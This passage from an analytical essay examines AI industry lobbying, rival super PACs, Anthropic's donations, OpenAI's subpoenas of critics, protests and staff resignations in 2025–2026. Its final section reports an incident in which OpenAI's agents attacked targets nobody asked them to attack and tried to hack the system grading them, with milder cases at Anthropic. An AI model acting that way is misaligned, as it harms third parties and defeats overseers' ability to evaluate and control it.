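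Much of the lobbying went through trade groups. AppleInsider, citing the Financial Times, reported that INCOMPAS was pressing for the moratorium on behalf of members that included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. An anonymous technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the moratorium came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the big companies all wanted it but had been afraid to make such a greedy request themselves. David Sacks also supported it, calling it the "correct small government position", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Four months later, he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

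Amodei wrote in the New York Times that he sympathised with the wish for simpler rules but that a moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument". He argued that it would leave the country with no state action and no national policy. But Anthropic still belonged to TechNet, which had suggested a moratorium of its own.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the clause as the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the Republican opposition, was worried about musicians and children, and other Republicans objected to taking power from the states, so the vote is weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

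A company's support for the moratorium is imperfect evidence of what it thought about safety bills. The campaign group Public Citizen found that the clause would probably have overridden more than 200 state laws, including rules on fake sexual images and on software that sets rents. A company could have wanted relief from those laws without having a view on the safety bills. OpenAI's request for a voluntary federal framework is stronger evidence, because it would have left no binding safety law at the state or federal level. A lab that wanted regulation to protect it from competitors would have asked for a compulsory framework.

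### The executive order of December 2025

Supporters of preemption tried again in December 2025, when they failed to get a similar measure into the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order, which the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prints in full, relies on lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

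- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose access to part of the federal money for broadband.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state ones.
- White House advisers must draft a law that preempts conflicting state laws but spares those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

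Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) reports that Sacks championed the order, and that it followed months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz. Two months earlier, Sacks had accused one lab of using state rules to shut out competitors. The order he championed gave two of that lab's biggest competitors, OpenAI and Google, what they had asked for.

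The order is a better candidate for capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard than anything Anthropic has done. Federal policy moved towards what the industry wanted, and the companies had lobbied for that change. It is less clear whether their lobbying caused it, because Trump and Sacks already favoured light regulation. The order has also had limited effect. Illinois passed its audit law seven months later, and members of the House were still drafting a three-year preemption in June 2026 (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC was still contesting the government's power to override state laws in late November (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

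The order's main economic argument is that fifty sets of rules are hardest on startups. This is a reasonable argument against laws that apply to everyone who uses AI, such as the Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that the order criticises by name, but a poor one against the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which largely exempt startups.

US lobbying disclosures record how much a company spends and on which subjects, but not what it asks for, and a company that works through a trade group can keep its own total low. Written comments to federal agencies are more informative. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments from 40 consultations related to AI and found little sign that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match. In comments of equal length, civil society groups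 cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and trade groups about 1.7 times as many.

That result counts against one way capture might work, but it doesn't help much with the dispute over AI safety, because Tran and colleagues counted safety groups with all other civil society organisations and did not record whether commenters asked for stricter or looser rules.

### Two networks of super PACs

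A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections, as long as it doesn't donate to candidates or coordinate with them. In 2024, the cryptocurrency industry showed how a single-issue super PAC could frighten legislators by spending tens of millions of dollars against a few of them. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, copied the method for AI.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
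|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no preemption without them |
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Dario Amodei, $1 million; other staff of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
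| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Related nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Money raised, by its own account | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by the end of June 2026 |

The information on donors and aims comes mainly from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and the totals from two Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which is also an investor in OpenAI.

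News reports often misleadingly call the two networks OpenAI's and Anthropic's. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of Federal Election Commission records for The Intercept, attributes Leading the Future's money to OpenAI's president and investors. Brockman, the president, may have been acting on his own political views, but the network's main demand, a national framework in place of state laws, was also OpenAI's.

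Amodei's gift is also personal, and it was only a small part of Public First's money. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the Public First super PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees. In the same period, the nonprofit Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic committee.

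### What Anthropic's gifts to the nonprofit could pay for

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reported in April that Anthropic had restricted the first gift to public education and policy work, so it could not be used for elections. Nearly everyone had initially assumed that it was for elections. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic (2026) stated the restriction when it announced the second gift, and said that it covered federal, state and local elections.

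Anthropic may have imposed the condition out of legal caution rather than principle. Transformer also says the earlier silence probably helped Public First, because politicians and other donors believed a very rich company was paying for its campaigns.

Education and electioneering are also hard to tell apart. Public First Action ran an advertisement praising Representative Josh Gottheimer and urging people in New Jersey to call him about AI safeguards. Because the advertisement didn't tell anyone how to vote, it may not count as political activity under the tax rules.

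Restricted money can also make room for unrestricted money. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, a nonprofit like Public First Action must spend less than half its budget on elections. By the end of June it had raised about $60 million from donors other than Anthropic. If it had only that money, and spent all of it, the most it could put into elections would be just under

$60 million / 2 = $30 million.

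With Anthropic's $40 million, all of which must go to other work, the limit rises to just under

($60 million + $40 million) / 2 = $50 million.

A gift that can't pay for campaign advertisements could therefore allow other donors to spend up to $20 million more on elections. It probably hadn't done so by the summer, because the nonprofit's known payments to super PACs were well below either limit.

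The other $60 million is a bigger obstacle to judging Public First's independence, because nonprofits of this type don't have to name their donors. Bloomberg (2026) noted criticism of how little Public First discloses. Money from philanthropists with no stake in a lab would be good evidence that support for regulation doesn't depend on Anthropic. But if much of the $60 million came from Anthropic's shareholders, the network is closer to Anthropic than the restriction on the company's gifts suggests.

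Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, is no more open. WIRED found influencers' posts on TikTok and Instagram that carried the group's messages but were not marked as advertising. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, publicised the investigation in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026).

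### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. Leading the Future made him its first big target. According to Sledge, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries nationwide, including $21.3 million (42%) supporting or opposing Bores.

Other counts differ because they include different committees. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, adds other committees that favour regulation and counts $19 million for him and $8 million against. On either count, his supporters spent roughly twice as much as Leading the Future.

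Bores lost on 23 June. Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote and told the two AI companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so Leading the Future should not be credited with the result. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that future candidates were unlikely to be scared away from the subject.

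Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were mainly sending a message to other politicians. He said Leading the Future wanted them to be afraid to write AI rules without the industry's approval, while Public First wanted them to know that somebody would defend them if they wrote such rules. He also thought Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic hadn't backed state laws.

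Lab employees gave to Bores directly as well, and not only at Anthropic. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* had recorded these donations by early June:

| Employer | Contributions to Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56 | $186,000 |
| Google | 30 | $73,800 |
| OpenAI | 21 | $57,500 |
| Microsoft | 8 | $23,000 |
| Meta | 7 | $16,250 |

Nearly half of this money came from people who work for Anthropic's competitors. The OpenAI donors supported a candidate whom their company's president was paying to defeat. They are a small, politically active minority of the staff, and the sums are tiny compared with the super PACs' spending, but they had no obvious commercial reason to help someone who wrote a law that binds their employer.

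### The general election

After New York, both networks became more cautious. At the end of October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and suggested the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

Its largest expenditure on a competitive race was the $4.8 million that two of its committees spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

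The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so these defeats are weak evidence of what voters think about AI policy. Some reports also make the AI industry's losses look larger by combining them with cryptocurrency's. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a joint total of $250 million, of which cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million. Stan puts the AI networks' share at $79 million across 68 seats.

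### What the accusers own

Andreessen Horowitz has argued since SB 1047 that safety rules protect big labs from startups. It has a large financial interest in this because it invests in AI startups, including Mistral, which publishes open models. Sacks also made his career investing in startups. R Street, which compared the labs to bootleggers, gets some of its funding from Google and Amazon, according to Obsolete. It also published the May 2024 post by the policy analyst Adam Thierer that seems to have started the campaign for a moratorium.

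None of this refutes either group's arguments. But anyone who dismisses Public First because a lab funds it should be equally suspicious of Leading the Future, since both sides have paid for political campaigns on a question that affects the value of their shares.

The accusers also have mixed interests. Google and Amazon, which fund R Street, are both large investors in Anthropic and would gain from any rule that protected Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in OpenAI, so if safety rules moved business from startups to the leading labs, the firm would lose on its startup investments but gain on its OpenAI shares.

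Leading the Future's donor list is evidence against the entry-barrier theory. Brockman's wealth depends on OpenAI, the best-known incumbent, while Andreessen and Horowitz own stakes in many companies that hope to compete with it. If state safety laws helped OpenAI at the expense of startups, Brockman and the two investors would have opposite interests in those laws. But they funded the same campaign, which suggests that they all expected the rules to cost them money.

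### What the spending says about the labs' motives

People who say that "the labs" want regulation have to explain why OpenAI's president became one of the biggest donors to a campaign against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 5% chance of this if the leading labs generally wanted safety rules as protection from rivals, and a 40% chance if they mostly wanted to avoid rules. The likelihood ratio is

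0.40 / 0.05 = 8,

which would take someone from even odds to 8 to 1 against the claim, or a probability of 89%. A donation by one man could be a personal quirk, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all asked for preemption as companies, and those requests point the same way. As a general claim about the labs, it is false.

Commercial interests could still explain Anthropic's spending. When it announced its first gift, the company denied that the policies it was paying to promote were for its own benefit or would hold back smaller developers (Anthropic, 2026). There are several commercial reasons to doubt the first denial. Supporting regulation fits Anthropic's image as the careful lab, and Rogelberg thinks a patchwork of state laws benefits the company. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, argues that companies can no longer oppose every rule because the public is too worried about AI, so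 each tries to put itself "in the driver's seat".

Anthropic's best commercial reason for supporting Public First Action is to limit Chinese competition, which has little to do with state safety laws. Its list of priorities for the group includes tighter export controls on AI chips, and in July it added measures to stop foreign labs from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Both would mainly hurt Chinese labs, whose cheap open models compete with Anthropic's, and both resemble an entry barrier far more than a safety report does. A lab that sincerely fears an arms race with China could also want these measures, since it may think a comfortable American lead is safer, so they fit both Anthropic's safety concerns and its commercial interests.

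The money itself proves little about sincerity because it was so cheap. With revenue running at $65 billion a year, Anthropic earns about $7.4 million an hour, so its $40 million cost it

40 / 7.4 = 5.4 hours

of sales. Amodei's $1 million was an even smaller sacrifice. At the price of Anthropic's November listing, the seven founders' shares are worth an average of $20 billion each, and $1 million is 0.005% of that. The greater cost was political, since Anthropic was supporting a campaign against preemption while the president was trying to achieve it.

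An explanation based on commercial strategy also has to account for why OpenAI and Anthropic chose opposite sides, since they sell similar products to many of the same customers and are bound by the same state laws. If backing regulation were plainly profitable for a leading lab, we would expect OpenAI's president to have funded it too. The companies' executives may disagree about the danger, or the companies may have chosen different brands, one bold and one careful. Campaign finance records can't distinguish between these explanations, because a company that chose caution as its brand would make the same donations as one that believed in it.

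## Campaigns by safety groups and former employees against the labs

Some safety groups have called for a halt to the training of stronger models, which goes much further than asking for audits and safety reports. They have also tried to stop OpenAI from turning into an ordinary company and blocked the doors of Anthropic's headquarters. Some lab employees have given up money, or risked it, to criticise their employers in public. None of this looks like work done for the labs' benefit, although critics have suggested ways it could be.

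### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute published its best-known open letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Labs and independent experts would use the time to agree on safety rules. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks.

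No lab paused in response to the letter. Altman replied that it was short on technical detail about where a pause was needed, and added that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 yet anyway. Musk signed the letter the same month he registered the company that became xAI. It is reasonable to doubt his motives, since a newcomer gains if the leader has to pause, but most of the other signatories were not starting a lab.

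In October 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bengio and Russell signed this statement too, along with people as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Labs could have kept selling their existing models under the prohibition, but OpenAI and Meta would have had to give up their publicly announced goal of building superintelligence.

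The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which required nothing of them, but none of them signed this one. They may have had honest reasons, such as doubting that anyone could enforce a ban in China. Still, both the exploitation claim and the bias claim predict that executives will sign a warning but not a call to ban what they are building.

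The institute also has outside experts grade the labs' safety practices. In July 2025 Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, and xAI and Meta a D each. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people. Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, is an investor in Anthropic, so a cynic might suspect that the grades favored it. But Anthropic may simply have had the best practices of a poor group, and a C+ does little to promote the company.

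### The campaign against OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a company that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it announced a plan to end that control. Musk was already suing to stop the change. Encode, the youth-led group behind two of California's safety bills, filed an amicus brief (a submission from someone who is not a party to the case) that supported some of his arguments.

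In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees argued in a court brief that the nonprofit's control was central to OpenAI's mission. Any who still held shares were opposing a conversion that investors wanted. That month, other former staff and the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton signed an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the conversion. The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, later organised a letter demanding openness about it. More than 10,000 people signed that letter, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

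The campaigners won part of what they wanted. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control, and by July a judge had called the original plan "now-abandoned", as MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reports. OpenAI completed a revised conversion that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal authority and a 26% stake, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* notes that its board largely overlaps with the company's. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that had questioned the plan, also said the two were very closely tied.

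This campaign threatened OpenAI's ability to raise money, so OpenAI can't have been behind it. But Anthropic and xAI would both have gained from a weaker OpenAI, and OpenAI noticed this.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, OpenAI began sending subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to nonprofits that had criticised the conversion. Field counted at least seven recipients, including Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI also subpoenaed some individuals separately. That month, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

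Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Musk was suing the company for his own financial benefit and that Encode had supported his suit without fully disclosing its funders. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary described the effort as a way to expose conflicts of interest (The Decoder, *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*).

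Calvin replied that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it. He believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics while legislators were still debating SB 53. Kwon published the list of nine requests to show that they were about Musk. *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by thezvi that is hostile to OpenAI, reproduces the list in full.

| Request | What OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|
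| 1, 4 and 8 | Documents on any part Musk played in founding or funding Encode, or in an open letter to OpenAI |
| 2 and 3 | Documents on contacts about OpenAI or the lawsuit with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute |
| 5 | The name of every funder, with amounts and dates |
| 6 | All documents about OpenAI's governance and structure |
| 7 | All documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI |
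| 9 | All documents about Musk's February 2025 bid for OpenAI, or anyone else's |

Kwon's explanation covers most of the list but not requests 6 and 7. If OpenAI had only wanted to know whether Musk was paying Encode, request 4 would have been enough. Kwon answered that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that the rest of the wording made the real target clear. Lawyers do work this way, but Field reports that OpenAI also asked another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, for everything it had on the vetoed SB 1047 and on a bill that might have blocked the conversion. One broad request might be careless drafting, but requests about three bills suggest that OpenAI was interested in how the groups lobby.

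The judge had let OpenAI look into Musk's attempt to buy it, but reconsidered after seeing the scope of the company's requests. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that the court blocked further inquiries into the $97.4 billion offer for the time being.

The subpoenas were expensive for such small organisations, even those that handed over very little. Encode, which had three full-time staff, would have owed thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in fees if lawyers had not worked for free. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer refused, at least one because of the dispute. His group had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, and he told Field that if Musk was funding it, Musk was being very thrifty. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said OpenAI could have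 shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal costs.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, wrote that the subpoenas didn't seem great. He said that writing this was "possibly a risk to my whole career" and warned the company against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

OpenAI was in effect making its own version of the capture charge. It suspected that safety campaigners served Musk, whereas Sacks thinks they serve Anthropic. Its suspicion of Musk himself was reasonable, since he had tried to buy the company. In April 2026 Kwon was still asking two attorneys general to investigate him (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026). It was also fair to question the Future of Life Institute, because Musk had funded its research programme in 2015. But OpenAI has not published evidence that he directed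 any of the groups, and an institute under his control would be very unlikely to have given xAI a D.

The subpoenas are strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI regards safety groups as useful allies. They are weaker evidence against the exploitation claim. In R Street's analogy, bootleggers profit when Baptists preach against alcohol. OpenAI could similarly profit from safety groups' advocacy and still subpoena the groups that campaign against it.

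### Hunger strikes, marches and arrests

Some protesters have held hunger strikes outside the labs' offices. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, went without food outside Anthropic for about a month. Two others began hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London, and one of them, Michael Trazzi, stopped after a week on medical advice. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing more powerful models if the other leading labs did too.

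The protests of 2026 were larger than earlier ones, but none was huge. The table draws on Hunter's *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (2026) and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). For the November protest, it uses KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) and Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026).

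| Date | Where | How many | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco | 1 hunger striker | Stop the race to build more powerful AI |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | 2 hunger strikers | A public promise to stop if other labs stop |
| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, then Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | Hundreds | "Stop the AI race"; one giant banner called for a pause |
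| 20 October 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | About two dozen, with rallies across 50 US cities and campuses | Freeze development until the public and Congress set rules |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Over 100, about four of whom police arrested | Ban recursive self-improvement |

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing or training their own successors, the process Good described in 1965. Banning it would hurt the leading labs most, because they have the best systems for doing it.

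Anthropic, the lab with the closest ties to the safety movement, was a target in three of these five protests, including one on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. If the movement existed to protect Anthropic, its members would not have targeted it, especially on that day. Most protesters sacrificed much less than someone who goes a month without food, though. A police lieutenant told Pho that the four people under arrest, including Reichstadter, would be released with a ticket and a court date.

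The protesters come from several movements. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions founded Irreplaceable, the nonprofit behind the October rallies, and some of the signs outside OpenAI were about data centres' use of water. On the day of Anthropic's listing, police arrested at least four people who tried to block the Nasdaq building in New York. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) describes their main complaints as the military's use of Claude and the danger to pension funds if AI shares crash. The Nasdaq protest is evidence of how many people dislike Anthropic, but it doesn't show what safety groups want.

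### What insiders gave up

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to handle AGI responsibly, refused to sign. He expected to lose about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested shares, so he didn't lose the money. But he had refused when he expected to lose it, which is evidence that his concern was sincere.

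In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees, nearly all from OpenAI, published a letter asking labs to let staff raise safety concerns publicly without retaliation. Four of the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, presumably because they thought their jobs were at risk. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks. The move doesn't make his complaint false, but leaving for a well-paid job at a rival is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving the industry.

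Jacob Coxon, 27, said he was leaving the AI industry after working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

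Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, contrasts him with researchers who resigned from other labs over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested. He hasn't said how many shares he gave up. With invented numbers, suppose that Anthropic had promised him $4 million in shares, spread evenly over four years. At six months he would have received

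$4 million × 0.5 / 4 = $500,000.

He could have waited until November, collected this sum and then published the same posts. The other $3.5 million would have been pay for work he no longer wanted to do, so it shows how well paid the job he left was, not what he lost by speaking early.

Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which might benefit if he damaged Anthropic, but he attacked both companies, and a ban would hurt both. How long he worked at Anthropic is disputed. Paddo cites a report that he joined only in July, and critics who say he stayed six weeks. If they are right, he had longer to wait for his first Anthropic shares, so he gave up less by leaving before he received them. Paddo also notes that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared. This shows that he planned the publicity, but anyone with a warning to spread would do the same.

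He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he believes the danger is real, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic has behaved badly.

Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was doing its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Sceptics think that talk of extinction makes a lab's products sound powerful, and Hubinger's estimate might do that. His admission that Anthropic lacked such a plan is much harder to see as an advertisement, especially as it came two months before the company sold shares to the public.

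A month after Coxon resigned, Bengio (2026) advised AI researchers who truly put safety first to leave the leading labs, in *Bengio*, an open letter published by the newsletter Transformer. He acknowledged the main argument for staying, that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He had already told the UN Security Council that the companies admit to catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (Bengio, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

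Bengio has an interest of his own. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he used the letter to recruit for it. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He is asking researchers to build a different kind of AI for less money, not to give up AI.

What Bengio says about himself is the letter's most useful evidence on the bias claim. He writes that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he calls this motivated reasoning. He was a professor, not a lab executive with billions in shares. If attachment to his work was enough to bias him, lab staff who also hold shares must find it even harder to judge the warnings fairly.

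If many worried employees took his advice and left, outsiders would also have fewer people to tell them what the labs were doing, and the labs would probably be more dangerous. Achiam and Hubinger could contradict their companies' public image because they still worked there.

### Could a halt help the labs?

A group that served the labs would be very unlikely to ask for a halt to their main business. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent group worried about extinction has a 30% chance of calling for a halt, and a group that exists to serve the labs has a 2% chance. The likelihood ratio is then

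0.30 / 0.02 = 15,

which would raise someone's confidence that the group is independent from 50% to 94%. Critics have three replies.

Whether a pause would freeze the leaders' advantage, as one argument holds, depends on what has to stop. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter covered only the training of models stronger than GPT-4. OpenAI would have had to wait, while Google, Anthropic and everyone else could have caught up. A six-month pause would have erased OpenAI's lead over a rival that was six months behind. Consistent with this, the best-known AI company heads to sign, Musk and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, were both behind OpenAI.

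A long halt to all training is a different matter, because it would save the labs a great deal of money. Imagine a lab that brings in $20 billion a year, spends $8 billion on running its models and $15 billion on developing new ones. It loses $3 billion a year. If a ban let it cut development to $3 billion, it would make

$20 billion − $8 billion − $3 billion = $9 billion.

So a halt could be profitable for a while, but the profits would last only if the ban also stopped weaker competitors from catching up. Otherwise, several companies would soon sell equally good models and prices would fall. Anthropic's investors were also paying for much better future models, and a permanent halt would destroy most of that value. The labs did not accept a pause in 2023 when 30,000 people called for one, which suggests they did not expect to profit from it.

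Another reply is that protest advertises the product. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions sceptics who see talk of danger as a way to make AI seem all-powerful. Coxon wrote that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". The shares he gave up are better evidence of this than his denial, which someone performing a stunt would also make. Pho suggests that the danger was part of the selling point in Anthropic's share-sale papers, which warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is poor evidence of marketing, since US law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and omitting it would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits.

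The labs probably do get some free publicity this way. Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views within a day, and some readers must have concluded that Anthropic's models were extraordinary. But the posts also prompted Senator Bernie Sanders to repeat his plan for a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, a risk few companies would choose to take for publicity.

The strongest reply is that the radical groups may be unrepresentative. Stop AI's demands are not evidence about a research group with a large budget and grants from funders who have held shares in Anthropic. The groups with the boldest demands are often tiny, although the Future of Life Institute, which asked for both the pause and the prohibition, is an important exception because it is one of the richest safety groups. A better test is which labs the more moderate groups criticise.

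| Group | What it has asked for | Labs it has criticised or campaigned against |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | A ban on recursive self-improvement | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Future of Life Institute | A pause, then a prohibition on superintelligence | All the leading labs |
| Encode | State safety laws; nonprofit control of OpenAI | OpenAI in court; its bills bind every large lab |
| The Midas Project | Openness about OpenAI's conversion | Mostly OpenAI |
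| METR | Independent evaluation | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Redwood Research | Better monitoring of AI agents | OpenAI |

The moderate groups have also criticised Anthropic, as in METR's October review and the attacks on the company's draft federal bill, but mostly through reports and public comments. They have opposed OpenAI more intensely, organising petitions and going to court.

OpenAI may have given safety groups more cause to campaign against it. It tried to free itself from a charity's control, threatened to take back departing employees' shares and sent subpoenas to its critics. The groups may also be gentler with Anthropic because they have friends there, or because some of their donors' wealth depends on the company. Both explanations could be true. They would be easier to separate if Anthropic did something as provocative as OpenAI's conversion and the same groups had to decide whether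 to sue.

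## Anthropic's call to slow down and its draft federal bill, autumn 2026

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress, and safety groups attacked the company over it. Dario Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down five weeks earlier, and the company sold shares in a record listing five weeks after the Politico report. The bill's weakness is evidence against Anthropic's sincerity, but the safety groups' reaction is evidence against the claim that the safety movement works for Anthropic.

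### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting AI to improve more slowly. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, which alarmed him because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He admitted that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic.

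The essay, which he published on 12 September, proposed three steps:

1. Each leading lab gives outside evaluators such as METR lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Labs in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve unchecked. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes it difficult.
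3. The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Amodei wanted labs to take long enough over each model to make it safe, not to stop training models. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

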